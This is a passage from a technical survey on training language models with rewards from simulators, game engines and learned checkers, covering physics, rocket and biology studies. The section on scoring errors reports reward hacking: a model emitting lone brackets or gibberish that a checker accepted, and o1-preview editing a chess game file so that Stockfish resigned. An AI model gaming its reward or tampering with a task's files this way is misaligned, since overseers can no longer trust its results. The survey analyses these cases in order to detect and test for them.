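Suppose a language model instead writes that the tension equals B's weight, 19.6 newtons, and pulls both blocks. This also gives 3.92 m/s² and 1.96 m/s. The answer is right, but the claim about the tension is false, because B would not accelerate if the string pulled it up as hard as gravity pulls it down. A simulator that records forces could catch the error, though it can't check everything a trace might contain:

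| Statement in the trace | Can the simulator check it? |
|---|---|
| "The tension is 19.6 newtons." | Yes. The recorded force is 11.76 newtons. |
| "A accelerates at 3.92 m/s²." | Yes. |
| "After half a second the kinetic energy is 9.6 joules." | Yes, if the program knows that this means both blocks. A alone has 5.8 joules. |
| "B's weight minus the tension equals B's mass times its acceleration." | For this scene, by inserting the recorded values. |
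| "On a rough table A would be slower." | Only by running a second simulation with friction. |
| "Energy conservation is the easier method here." | No. |

A wrong equation can pass the check because it happens to hold for one set of masses. Running the scene again with other masses would expose most of these coincidences.

### Sim2Reason: exam questions from simulated scenes

*Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators* (Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues, 2026) introduces Sim2Reason, a method that generates problems like this one automatically by building random scenes from a library of parts. The smallest parts are bodies, such as a block, a pulley or a spring. Bodies form larger units with fixed connection points, such as a block hanging from a pulley, and a program joins several units into a scene. Building scenes this way prevents absurd combinations.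 Every part also has its own text template, so the program can write the description of the scene. The library covers pulleys, collisions, springs, rolling objects, orbits, rockets that burn fuel, and charged particles.

MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator, then runs the scene and records velocities, forces, energies and string tensions. If an acceleration suddenly jumps, for instance because block A has hit the pulley, the program discards the record from that point on. It then picks a body, a quantity and a time at random and writes one of three kinds of question:

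- **Numeric:** How fast is A moving after 0.5 seconds?
- **Reverse:** A is moving at 1.96 m/s after 0.5 seconds. What is B's mass?
- **Symbolic:** How fast is A moving after time $t$, in terms of the two masses?

A model can answer some questions correctly by simplifying the scene. If block A were two stacked blocks, for example, a model could treat them as one without working out whether they slip. The program therefore simulates simplified versions of each scene, with one unit removed or a joint glued solid, and drops the question if any version gives the same answer as the full scene. This removes about 15% of questions. Some of those must be sound problems in which the simplification is correct physics, but a right answer to them is poor evidence that the model accounted for the whole scene.

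The reward is binary and depends only on the final answer. An answer within 5% of the recorded value earns a positive reward, and any other answer earns zero. In the example, any answer from 1.87 to 2.05 m/s would pass, including the one from the model that got the tension wrong. MuJoCo records the tension, but Prabhudesai and colleagues don't use it to check the reasoning. They train with GSPO, a variant of GRPO that limits each update using the probability of the whole answer instead of each token. As in DAPO, the program replaces questions whose answers all earn the same reward.

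### Gains on olympiad problems

The Qwen2.5 models trained for 200 steps on about 6,400 numeric questions, and the newer Qwen3-30B for 100 steps. This training included no human-written physics problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after training.

| Model | Simulated numeric questions | Textbook mechanics | Olympiad mechanics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.8 → 12.5 | 31.9 → 39.5 | 5.7 → 13.2 |
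| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.7 → 16.3 | 44.5 → 46.3 | 10.7 → 15.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.0 → 17.0 | 49.3 → 51.7 | 16.1 → 20.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 8.9 → 21.9 | 50.6 → 53.9 | 19.8 → 25.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 14.8 → 17.4 | 53.9 → 59.0 | 35.6 → 40.0 |

The olympiad problems come from the International Physics Olympiad, a competition for secondary-school students. The paper's abstract lists gains of 5 to 10 percentage points on them, but the detailed results show 4.3 to 7.5. With only 77 questions, a gain of 4.4 points is between three and four questions, so any one of these gains could be chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for all five gains together with those on 512 textbook problems, although the results aren't independent because the models were tested on the same questions.

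The 32-billion-parameter model also improved on every other test that Prabhudesai and colleagues report. Its score rose by 3.7 points on PHYSICS, a set of textbook problems, by 3.1 on OlympiadBench and by 4.4 on MATH 500. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition it rose from 10.8% to 12.5%, which is four more correct answers in 240 attempts. The gain was much larger on JEEBench, a set of problems from an Indian university entrance exam, where the score on mechanics questions rose from 34.4% to 52.3%. Prabhudesai and colleagues attribute this to how closely these questions match the simulated topics. But the same model gained only 3.3 points on the mechanics problems in PHYSICS, so something besides physics, such as better handling of the answer format, may have contributed.

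Supervised fine-tuning did worse than reinforcement learning. After training on 200,000 worked solutions by stronger models, the 32-billion-parameter model fell from 19.8% to 15.9% on the olympiad problems. Training on the simulated questions worked about as well as training on human-written ones. Qwen3-30B reached 40.0% after training on the simulated questions, while P1, a model of the same size trained on more than 5,000 curated physics problems, reached 38.6%, a difference of one question.

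The choice of training questions seems to matter, at least for the 3-billion-parameter model. Its olympiad score was 13.2% after training on filtered numeric questions, 7.1% without the shortcut filter, 7.5% with symbolic questions and 5.8% with reverse questions. The largest of these gaps is only about six olympiad questions.

Training also made Qwen3-30B's answers longer, and accuracy rose with length. Some of the gain may therefore come from working longer on each problem rather than from learning physics.

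One of the improved solutions in the paper illustrates a problem with rewarding only the final answer. A small mass hits a pivoted bar, and the task is to find the mass's speed afterwards. The trained model sets up the right equations, then gives the bar's rotation as 5.0 radians per second and computes 5 − 1.33 × 5.0 ≈ 4.30. That expression equals −1.65. The bar turns at 6.98 radians per second, which gives −4.30, so the mass bounces back at 4.30 m/s. The model selects 4.30 from the options, which is the right answer. Checking the 5.0 against a simulator's output could have revealed the error immediately. The published solution may be a condensed version of the trace, and the condensing could have introduced the error.

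### Rockets: a graded score for a design

An engineering design has no single correct answer, so a graded score suits it better than a tolerance. Simonds (2025), in *LLMs for Engineering*, had Qwen2.5-7B design rockets for a simulator called RocketPy. The model chooses the motor, body, fins, materials, parachutes and launch angle. For the first task, reaching an altitude of 3,048 metres (10,000 feet), the reward is

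$$R = 0.5\,R_{\text{altitude}} + 0.15\,R_{\text{cost}} + 0.15\,R_{\text{landing}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{drift}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{intact}}.$$

Every term except the last is graded. The altitude term, for example, falls linearly with the percentage error. The simulator computes the flight, but the weights define the goal, and Simonds chose them by judgement. On a 100-point scale, 30 metres of altitude error loses as many points as spending an extra $33. A rocket that breaks up in flight loses 10 points, so by this formula it could still score up to 90, a trade-off few engineers would accept.

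In the second task, the rocket has to land at a point 5.65 kilometres away. Landing accuracy counts for 75% of the reward, staying intact for 15%, and cost and a gentle landing for 5% each. (An equation in the paper gives staying intact only 5%, but then no design could score above 90, and the best one scored 95.6.)

| Best score | Altitude | Landing |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced amateur, ten attempts | 76.6 | 91.6 |
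| Best general model, with simulator feedback | 75.7 | 71.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after GRPO | 80.0 | 95.6 |

The trained model produced the best design in both tasks, but Simonds estimates that it needed about 3,000 simulated designs to overtake the human, who had ten. It also trained on the task it was tested on. The experiment therefore shows that GRPO can search for a good design, but it doesn't show that the model learned to design rockets for other targets.

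The study lacks a natural comparison, a conventional optimisation program given the same number of simulations. Simonds argues that language models need fewer simulations because they start from reasonable designs. In the landing task, however, the average reward started at 0.02, and a design earns 0.15 just for staying intact, so most of the early designs must have failed outright.

In chemistry, a program can estimate the energy of a proposed molecular structure, and the reward could rise as the energy falls. This reward would be graded but sensitive to error. At room temperature, an error of 1.4 kilocalories per mole in the energy difference between two forms of a molecule changes their predicted ratio tenfold. Someone would still have to choose the goal, because a stable molecule isn't necessarily useful.

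### Biology: predictions in place of experiments

Most questions about living cells have no rules as reliable as Newton's laws, so checking a prediction usually takes a slow, expensive laboratory experiment. *rbio1* (Istrate, Milletari and colleagues, 2025) uses another model's predictions instead.

A typical question is whether suppressing the gene AARS in HepG2 cells, a laboratory line of human liver cancer cells, would change the activity of the gene ATAD2B. The language model, Qwen2.5-3B, reasons and then answers yes or no. If an experiment has settled the question, the reward is 1 or 0. Otherwise a small neural network estimates the probability $p$ of an effect, and the reward depends on $p$. Istrate and colleagues call this soft verification.

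The reward reflects how confident the prediction is, but GRPO discards most of that information. Suppose a yes earns $p$ and a no earns $1-p$, and three of four answers are yes. With $p = 0.99$ the rewards are 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.01, and with $p = 0.51$ they are 0.51, 0.51, 0.51 and 0.49. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so in both cases the advantages are 0.58 for each yes and −1.73 for the no. A prediction of 0.51 therefore trains the model as strongly as a prediction of 0.99. The difference in confidence matters only when the answers also differ in other rewards, such as those for format and for mentioning the right genes. Dr. GRPO, which skips the division, would make the update 49 times as strong for $p = 0.99$ as for $p = 0.51$.

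Istrate and colleagues compared models trained on predictions with models trained on experimental results:

| Model | Real effects found | False alarms among pairs with no effect | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 52.9% | 48.5% | 52.2% |
| Trained on predictions | 80.7% | 9.8% | 85.5% |
| Trained on experimental results | 82.7% | 6.1% | 88.3% |

Training on predictions gives most of the benefit of training on experimental data. But the gap in false alarms is more serious than it looks, because most pairs of genes show no effect. Judging by the reported averages, roughly 69% of the effects predicted by the model trained on experimental data are real, compared with 57% for the model trained on predictions. A laboratory following up these effects would waste noticeably more work with the second model.

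In this comparison, the model trained on experiments had data from all four test cell lines. When neither model had experimental results from the cell line under test, they did about equally well. This supports using predictions for a new cell line when experiments on other lines exist, but it doesn't show that a model can do without experiments, because the small network was trained on experiments on the other three lines. The main results leave out the small network's own score, so readers can't tell from them whether the language model does better than the network that trained it.

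Biohub's *Reasoning with cells* acknowledges that training on soft outcomes could produce an inaccurate model, and describes comparing rbio1 with baseline language models as a check on this. That check is weak, because a model could beat the baselines and still have learned the network's mistakes. The comparison with training on experimental data is more informative.

Another version of rbio1 rewards part of the reasoning trace. The model writes down facts about the genes, and a program measures how many words or keywords those facts share with entries in the Gene Ontology, a database of gene functions. This reward is graded, but it measures overlap in wording, so a sentence that reverses a fact can share nearly all its words with the true one. *DC-W2S* (2026) instead trains a model to score individual reasoning steps, using cheap, unreliable labels because expert checks are costly or unavailable.

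### Does reinforcement learning help with unfamiliar biology?

According to the survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), biological reasoning models have recently moved from supervised learning to reinforcement learning, mostly with GRPO. *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (Fesser, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of each training stage on more than 100 models. The tasks were to predict how a genetic variant leads to disease, which gene a drug should target, and what a protein does. Each task had a familiar test set and an unfamiliar one, which covered, for example, a disease or species missing from the training data.

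Supervised fine-tuning kept improving results on familiar cases after it had begun to worsen them on unfamiliar ones. In the disease-pathway task, a 1.7-billion-parameter model went from about 68% to 90% on familiar cases over 16 passes through the data. On unfamiliar cases it peaked at about 73% after two to four passes and was back at 68% after 32. Reinforcement learning, starting from a good fine-tuned model, raised results on unfamiliar cases by about 5 points in this task. When eight passes were divided between the two methods, one to three passes of fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning generally worked best on unfamiliar cases. But a pass of reinforcement learning takes more computation than a pass of fine-tuning, so the divisions compared did not use equal amounts of computation.

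This adds some support for the way rbio1 was trained, but not for its use of predictions as rewards. Fesser and colleagues use biological models to encode the DNA, RNA or protein that the language model receives, much as Leela's network supplies QUEEN with the chess position. They also scored only final answers, and note that they can't fully separate biological reasoning from shortcuts as a result.

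### Calling the simulator while reasoning

Sim2Reason uses the simulator during training, and the finished model solves problems without it. The alternative is to let a model run the simulator while it works on a problem. *PhysMent* (Chan, Jha and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 105 MuJoCo scenes and 26 tools, which can apply a force, advance time, read a velocity or add an object. The prompt leaves out some of the information the model needs, so the model has to experiment.

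One task is to find out which of two spheres is hollow. A model could release both on a slope, advance time and read their positions. The hollow one falls behind, taking about 9% longer to roll the same distance. Harder tasks need a series of experiments, each depending on the result of the last. For example, a model could find the angle at which a block starts to slide by tilting a slope more or less after each trial.

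Seven models solved between 25% and 67% of the scenes. They did best on qualitative questions about a single concept, answering up to 80% correctly. On the hardest single-concept category, most scored below 30%. Chan and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to how the models experimented, and less to gaps in their knowledge of physics. The models answered too early, explored inefficiently or didn't use the readings consistently.

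A tool call gives the model a fact about the current problem, whereas training changes how it approaches later problems. The tool also has to work while the model is answering. Prabhudesai and colleagues first tried letting models write their own MuJoCo code but gave up because the code often failed to run or got the physics wrong. PhysMent avoids this by supplying finished scenes and tools.

The rocket study used its simulator both to give a model feedback and to train one. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet received the simulated results of its earlier altitude designs, its score rose from 63.0 to 74.8 over ten designs. Without feedback, the best of ten designs scored 69.7. The score with feedback is the best of three runs, so some of the difference may be luck. A much smaller model trained with GRPO reached 80.0, but only after thousands of simulations.

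### Which of these signals are graded or step-level?

| Signal | Graded? | Applies to steps? |
|---|---|---|
| Sim2Reason: answer within 5% | No | No |
| Rocket score | Yes | No |
| rbio1: experimental result | No | No |
| rbio1: predicted probability | Yes, but GRPO removes most of the grading | No |
| rbio1: overlap with the Gene Ontology | Yes | To the gene facts in the trace, with one total per answer |
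| PhysMent: tool readings | Not a reward | They inform steps but don't score them |

None of these projects checks the claims in a trace against simulated quantities, the way verifiable process supervision checks them against engine scores in chess. Mechanics would be a good place to try this, since MuJoCo already records most of the relevant numbers and a model can often calculate them in its trace. The checking program would have to work out which body, time and direction each number refers to. It should not penalise missing claims, because a solution that uses energy conservation may never mention tension.

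### The gap between simulator and world

Sim2Reason's results are good evidence of transfer from simulated questions to exam questions. Prabhudesai and colleagues call this transfer to the real world, but olympiad problems, like the simulations, have frictionless tables and massless strings. The models' answers could fit this idealised physics well and still be wrong about an actual pulley.

The rocket designs are closer to physical practice, although Simonds didn't build any. RocketPy has predicted the peak altitude of several real flights to within 2%, which is about 60 metres at the target altitude, so smaller differences between designs may not appear in real flights. In the landing task, the trained model's best design landed 12 metres from the target in simulation. But a real rocket that spends 100 seconds under its parachute would drift about 100 metres further if the wind were 1 m/s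 stronger than in the simulation. A more useful reward would average the score over many wind conditions and small manufacturing errors.

In biology, the reliability of the simulator is in doubt. *Toward trustworthy virtual cells* lists incomplete observation, brittle assumptions and poor transfer between settings as problems of early cell simulations. Newer models that learn from data are hard to rank. Stańczak and Niazi (2026) point out in *Explicit Mechanistic Operators in Predictive Virtual Cells* that the order depends on how the data is split, which genes are included and which measure is used. Someone choosing a model to supply rewards may therefore have no clear best candidate.

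A simulator can check a claim about a real event only after someone has reconstructed the event in it. In *PhySimCode*, Kundu, Gupta and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to write code that reproduces a simulated process shown in a video. The models scored 4.3 to 4.9 out of 5 on stating physical laws correctly, but only 1.5 to 2.5 on identifying the laws at work in the video. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, recovered 7.7% of the parameters to within 20%. A perfect score may be impossible, because some parameters, such as the mass of a ball in free fall, may not be recoverable from a video. Still, these models can't yet reliably turn a filmed event into a simulation for checking their reasoning.

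## Errors in the score and how models exploit them

Suppose a program scores the twelve equally good moves in the rook ending, and each score has a random error of typically 5 points. The scores are about right on average, but the highest of the twelve will be about 8 points too high. Training pushes a model towards the highest-scoring moves, so it favours moves that the program overrates. If the program makes the same error every time it scores a move, as a fixed surrogate does, more training reinforces the error instead of averaging it out.

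An engine can misjudge a position, a surrogate can fail on unfamiliar inputs, a simulator can have a bug, and the program that parses the model's answer can misread it. These faults leave different signs, so they need different tests.

### Positions that engines misjudge

A *fortress* is a position in which the weaker side can't win but can't be forced to lose either. In one simple example, White has a king, a dark-squared bishop and a pawn on the a-file, while Black has only a king, in the corner on a8. The pawn would have to promote on a8, a light square that the bishop can never attack. White can't drive the king out, and coming too close gives stalemate, so the game is a draw.

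An evaluation that counts material puts White four pawns ahead, which the Lichess formula converts to a win rate of 81%. The position is a draw, so the correct figure is 50%. Searching deeper hardly helps, because White still has the bishop and pawn at the end of every sensible line. The rules allow a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, but a search would have to look at least 100 plies ahead to reach it, and White can restart the count by pushing the pawn.

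Tablebases give the right value here because only four pieces are left. They don't cover fortresses with long chains of blocked pawns, where an engine may keep reporting a large advantage until the game ends. A model rewarded with such scores would learn to prefer a dead draw scored at 81 to a real advantage scored at 70. The error shows up as a high score that never turns into a win, and the simplest test is to let an engine play out the position for both sides.

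Other errors show up as contradictions between scores. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) compares Leela's scores for pairs of positions that must have the same value. For example, playing the only legal move can't change the expected result. Each evaluation used 400 search nodes.

| Positions compared | Scores differ by more than 5 points | By more than 25 points |
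|---|---|---|
| A board without pawns, and the same board rotated or reflected | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Before and after Leela's recommended move | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Before and after a forced move | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| The same position with the colours swapped | 0.07% | under 0.01% |

The first row uses 200,000 artificial positions and takes the largest difference among several versions of each board, which partly explains its high rate. The other rows use 400,000 positions from a game database. In one of these positions, from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chances at 68% and recommended a rook move that allowed White to force mate. After the move, it estimated Black's chances at 0%.

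Large contradictions are rare, but searching more reduces their number only slowly. Searching eight times as many nodes cut the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. If that trend continued, a hundredfold reduction would take roughly 160 to 6,000 times as much search. Fluri and colleagues also found failures of every type in Stockfish. Both engines have changed since 2023, so the exact rates are out of date.

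A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies the most promising candidates, searched for boards on which Leela contradicted itself. At 1,600 nodes, it found differences of more than 37.5 points up to nine times as often as random sampling did. Reinforcement learning is also a search for high scores, so an error rate measured on random positions can understate how often a trained model will run into scoring errors.

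Anyone who takes rewards from an engine can compare its scores before and after its recommended move, and leave out positions where they differ by more than, say, 10 points. This requires one extra evaluation per position and removes some of the small errors that GRPO can magnify. Swapping the colours is just as easy but finds far fewer problems, probably because engines often encode a position from the point of view of the player to move. Neither check finds a fortress, since the engine gives the same wrong score before and after each move.

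### The blind spot in Go programs

In Go, researchers found a much larger error by training a program to look for it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), by Wang, Gleave and colleagues, describes an adversary that learned by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary lets KataGo surround a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds and captures the ring of stones that KataGo has just formed. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them.

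This *cyclic attack* won 97% of games against a 2022 version of KataGo that used 4,096 simulations per move. A later version of the adversary could still win when KataGo used 10 million. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the attack and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

A language model rewarded with KataGo's scores could learn to ignore the same danger. Checking the scores with another Go program might not reveal the problem, because the attack also works against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai, Golaxy and FineArt, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

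In December 2022, KataGo's developer began to repair the weakness by starting some training games from cyclic positions, at first 0.08% of them. The new networks defended well against the original adversary. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new adversaries against these networks and tried two defences of their own. For the first, they alternated between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds. For the second, they used a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, instead of KataGo's type of network, which mainly combines information from neighbouring points.

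| Defence | Result against an attacker |
|---|---|
| Training on cyclic positions, network from December 2023 | A new attacker wins 65% at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536 |
| The same with more positions added, network from May 2024 | A new attacker wins 56% at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | The last attacker wins 42% at 65,536 visits; a separately trained one wins 81% at 512 |
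| Vision transformer | Still loses to cyclic attacks |

The defenders learned to recognise the attacks they had seen, but small changes to the shape of the ring fooled them again. Human players would find the variants about equally easy to defend against. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't use a ring. KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating positions then prevents it from recapturing. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, and training it took about 6% of the computation used to train KataGo.

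Ju, Wu and colleagues, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), mixed the two types of network. The cyclic adversary's success rate fell from 70% to 24% in games from 24 fixed openings. But they tested only the original adversary, not one trained against the mixed network, and the networks that Tseng and colleagues studied could also beat old adversaries before losing to new ones. The original attack has therefore largely stopped working on newer KataGo networks, but the underlying weakness was still there in May 2024.

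### When the reward rises and the quality falls

A surrogate adds errors because it imitates its slower source well only on inputs like those it was trained on. As a language model trains, its answers shift towards those the surrogate overrates, because they earn higher rewards. The reward then keeps rising while the quality it is supposed to measure falls, which researchers call *reward over-optimisation*.

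Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tracked both the training score and the estimated share of correct answers while training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with GRPO. A rule-based program compared each answer with the reference answer, and a learned checker with 1.5 billion parameters reviewed those the program rejected. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o independently graded answers to 1,000 training questions to estimate how many were correct. On a separate sample of ordinary answers, GPT-4o's verdicts agreed closely with those of two people.

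For about 450 iterations, the reward and GPT-4o's grades stayed close together. Then the reward jumped. GPT-4o's grades fell steeply towards the end of the run, and accuracy on the test problems collapsed. The model had learned to output a single character such as "{", or a long stretch of gibberish, which the checker accepted as a correct answer.

Fine-tuning had raised the share of correct answers this checker recognised from 49% to 62%, and the share of its acceptances that were right from 68% to 73%. Those figures came from ordinary attempts at a solution, so they are a poor guide to how the checker treats a lone bracket. The best model trained with the fine-tuned checker averaged 55.6% on the test problems, compared with 55.0% with the rules alone and 57.3% with the checker before fine-tuning.

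The earlier version of the checker was also vulnerable, accepting meaningless symbols as correct 23.6% of the time in a separate test. Huang and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5-7B wasn't strong enough to discover this weakness during training. So a run without a collapse is weak evidence that the checker is sound, because a stronger model might exploit it.

The ChessBench surrogate probably carries less risk when each answer is a single move. The positions come from a fixed dataset, and the surrogate learned scores for every legal move in similar positions. In full games, the model influences which positions it reaches, so it could steer towards those that the surrogate overrates. Despite the surrogate's errors, the models that Kim and colleagues trained with it found many more of the best moves, and the surrogate doesn't determine which moves count as best.

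Detecting over-optimisation takes little compute when the slower source of scores is still available. Scoring 1,000 chosen moves with Stockfish at 100,000 nodes each would take about 100 seconds on one core, at a million nodes per second. A team could do this at every checkpoint and stop training when the average Stockfish score diverges from the average training reward. The sample should include the answers with the highest rewards, because a new exploit may be too rare at first to affect the average.

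### Simulator bugs that pay

A simulator with a bug fails to follow its own equations, which is a separate problem from those equations not matching the real world. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune, Misevic and colleagues, 2018) collects early cases. In one, an evolutionary algorithm was designing a cable system to stop landing aircraft, and it scored better for putting less force on the aircraft. It found settings that produced a force large enough to destroy a real aircraft but too large for the program to store. The number overflowed to zero, which earned a perfect score.

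A model can exploit such a bug only if it controls what goes into the simulator. A model that designs rockets does, since it chooses the dimensions and materials. In Sim2Reason, a program builds the scenes and the model only answers questions about them, although a bug could still make a reference answer wrong. Typical symptoms are a nearly perfect score and physically impossible values, such as energy that appears from nowhere. Rerunning the best designs with a smaller time step or in a second simulator would expose many of these errors.

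Language models can also exploit the software around an engine. In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o1-preview command-line access to a computer and told it to win a chess game against Stockfish. In some runs, the model replaced the position stored in the game file with one in which it was winning, and Stockfish resigned. Stockfish evaluated that position correctly, but the position had not come from legal moves in the game. Replaying the recorded moves with a separate rules program would catch this.

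*CheatBench* (2026), a benchmark for reward gaming by AI agents, blocks this route in its board-game tasks, which are thirty hard chess puzzles against Stockfish and twenty Go positions against KataGo. The agent can access some files and make moves through a tool, but it has no command line and cannot access the files with the Go reference moves.

The Go tasks still depend on KataGo's evaluation of the position, because the agent has at most eight moves per game and wins only if KataGo resigns. If KataGo evaluated its lost ring of stones as safe, an agent that had found a winning cyclic attack might get no credit. The benchmark's designers chose the positions using repeated engine searches, which they acknowledge do not prove that the moves win.

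### When the program misreads the answer

A correct scoring rule doesn't help if the program misreads the answer. Rule-based checkers for mathematics rarely accept a wrong answer, but they often reject a right one written in an unexpected form, such as "3 hours" where the reference has "180 minutes". Huang and colleagues tested three popular checkers on answers by a strong 32-billion-parameter model. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but on the hardest dataset they accepted only about 78% of the correct answers.

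A checker that compares text can reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form. This problem grows as models improve, because stronger models solve harder questions, whose answers can take more forms. Training then teaches the model to avoid correct answers that the checker doesn't recognize. In chess, for example, "Re8", "Re8#" and "e1e8" can all refer to the same move. The checker can avoid the problem by playing the move on a board and comparing the resulting position instead of the text.

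Learned checkers recognise more forms of an answer, but they are easier to fool. Huang and colleagues tested several of them with thirteen types of nonsense answer to 471 problems. The 7-billion-parameter mathematics version of Qwen2.5 accepted meaningless symbols 29.7% of the time, and the 72-billion-parameter mathematics version accepted them 18.9% of the time. The general 72-billion-parameter version accepted them only 0.4% of the time, so the kind of training seems to matter as well as the size.

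The most reliable small checker was xVerify, which gives a verdict without first writing out its reasoning. Its 3-billion-parameter version accepted at most 1.1% of the nonsense answers in each of the main categories. When Huang and colleagues used it for training, the average reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's grade. They suggest that writing out reasoning makes a checker easier to mislead because the nonsense can influence that reasoning before the verdict.

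A reasoning trace gives a model more ways to mislead the reader. It can repeat a candidate move, leave out claims it would probably get wrong, or recognize checkmate from the hash sign in the notation. As an example of repetition, outcome-only training cut the number of different moves Qwen3-8B discussed from 2.20 to 1.65. Kim and colleagues count each move only once per trace, so repeating a well-judged move can't raise the score. Penalizing missing numbers discourages the model from leaving out claims, and removing the hash sign from move lists stops it from reading checkmate off the notation.

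Even a carefully designed claim reward can have gaps. In the one that Kim and colleagues use, if both the claimed advantage and the engine's figure are above five pawns, the program treats the error as two pawns at most. Suppose the engine gives White an advantage of 6 pawns. A claim of 3 pawns earns nothing, but a claim of 99 pawns earns

$$1 - \frac{2.0 - 0.1}{3.0 - 0.1} \approx 0.34.$$

A model that is unsure how large a winning advantage is could earn more reward by exaggerating it. Nobody seems to have checked whether the trained models do this. Developers can look for scoring errors like this before training by giving the reward program absurd claims and checking whether any earn credit.

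### Symptoms and tests

| Fault | Symptom | Test | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortress | A high score never turns into a win | Play out the position with an engine on both sides | A real win that the engine can't find |
| Search stops too early | The score changes sharply after the recommended move | Search to a greater depth | Errors that persist at every depth |
| Inconsistent evaluation | Equivalent positions get different scores | Score mirrored positions, and compare scores before and after forced or recommended moves | Errors that the engine repeats consistently |
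| Blind spot | The engine loses from positions it scores as winning | Use a second engine with a different design, or train an attacker | Mistakes that both engines share |
| Over-optimised surrogate | The reward rises but the slower source's score doesn't | Re-score random and high-reward answers at each checkpoint | Errors in the slower source |
| Simulator or software bug | Scores are nearly perfect, or physical values are impossible | Use a smaller time step or a second simulator; replay recorded moves | Bugs that both programs share |
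| Misread answer | Strange answers earn high rewards, or correct ones earn none | Have people inspect the highest scorers and a sample of rejected answers | Errors that the readers can't recognise |

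## Choosing between computed scores and human labels

People can catch some of the errors that engines share and judge qualities that no program scores, but they are slow, expensive and inconsistent. Most of the evidence on using human labels for reasoning comes from mathematics, where researchers first paid people to mark each step of a solution and then looked for ways to avoid that expense.

### From human step labels to sampled continuations

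Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K in two ways. One version imitated worked solutions written by people, and the other received feedback only on its final answers. The two versions gave wrong final answers about equally often (22.3% and 23.5%). Among solutions with the right answer, however, 11.4% of those from the first version contained a faulty step, compared with 19.8% of those from the second.

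They also paid annotators to find the first major mistake in solutions the model had written. Every step before the mistake counts as correct and every later step as incorrect, so 1,560 solutions yielded 9,856 step labels. Annotators made only one judgement per solution, so these labels are less informative than the same number of independent judgements would be.

They used these labels to train a *process reward model*, a network that predicts whether the steps so far are correct. An *outcome reward model* was trained only on whether the final answer was right. When each network helped choose among 96 solutions per problem, 3.5% of the right answers chosen with the process model contained a faulty step, compared with 4.4% for the outcome model. That difference is well within the disagreement between annotators. The outcome model had apparently learned to check steps too, since its predictions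 matched the human step labels 85% of the time but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad reasoning rarely leads to the right answer. In chess, a model may have only about thirty moves to choose from, so it can pick the best one even when its reasoning is nonsensical.

OpenAI then collected far more labels. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) reports 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 solutions. The team kept about 800,000 of these labels, covering 75,000 solutions. Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral. They saw the correct final answer but no worked solution, since a worked solution might have biased them towards one method.

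The resulting process model chose among up to 1,860 solutions per problem and picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 competition problems. On 234 questions from recent exams, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for an outcome model. The two models had very different training data, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison on identical solutions, with the large process model supplying the labels instead of people. Step labels gave better results than outcome labels at every dataset size. Lightman and colleagues suggest that Uesato and colleagues saw little difference because they had so few step labels. But Lightman's team tested only how well the reward models select solutions, and did not use the rewards to train a model.

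*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced human labelers with a second language model, which continues the solution several times from each step. A step is labeled 1 if any continuation reaches the right answer, and 0 otherwise. A softer version uses the share of continuations that succeed. This share estimates a state value, just as averaging the results of played-out games does for a game position. Both labels measure whether success is still possible, not whether the step is true.

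If the second model repairs a step's error one time in ten, the step is wrongly marked good 34% of the time with four continuations and 57% with eight. But more continuations help with hard problems. If the model succeeds one time in five from a sound step, that step is wrongly marked bad 41% of the time with four continuations and 17% with eight.

Wang and colleagues labelled 160 steps by hand and found that automatic labels were 86% accurate when based on four continuations from a 70-billion-parameter model. Accuracy fell with more continuations. They built their training set with a 7-billion-parameter model and eight continuations, so its labels may be less accurate. The set covers about 440,000 solutions, roughly four times as many as OpenAI's. A reward model trained on it chose better solutions than one trained on OpenAI's human labels, but the labels may not be the only reason, because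 people had labelled solutions by a GPT-4 model and the test used solutions by Llama models. Using the step scores as rewards raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 77.9% to 84.1%, compared with 81.8% for an outcome model's rewards.

### Step labels in 2025 and 2026

More recent work mostly uses language models or formal checkers to label steps, and people to audit samples. *VersaPRM* (2025) uses synthetic data to extend step labels beyond mathematics. Its rubric requires a good step to be correct, easy to verify, appropriate and insightful. A step that takes extensive effort to verify counts as bad even if it is true, so the rubric would be a poor fit for deep chess lines, where a correct move can be hard to verify.

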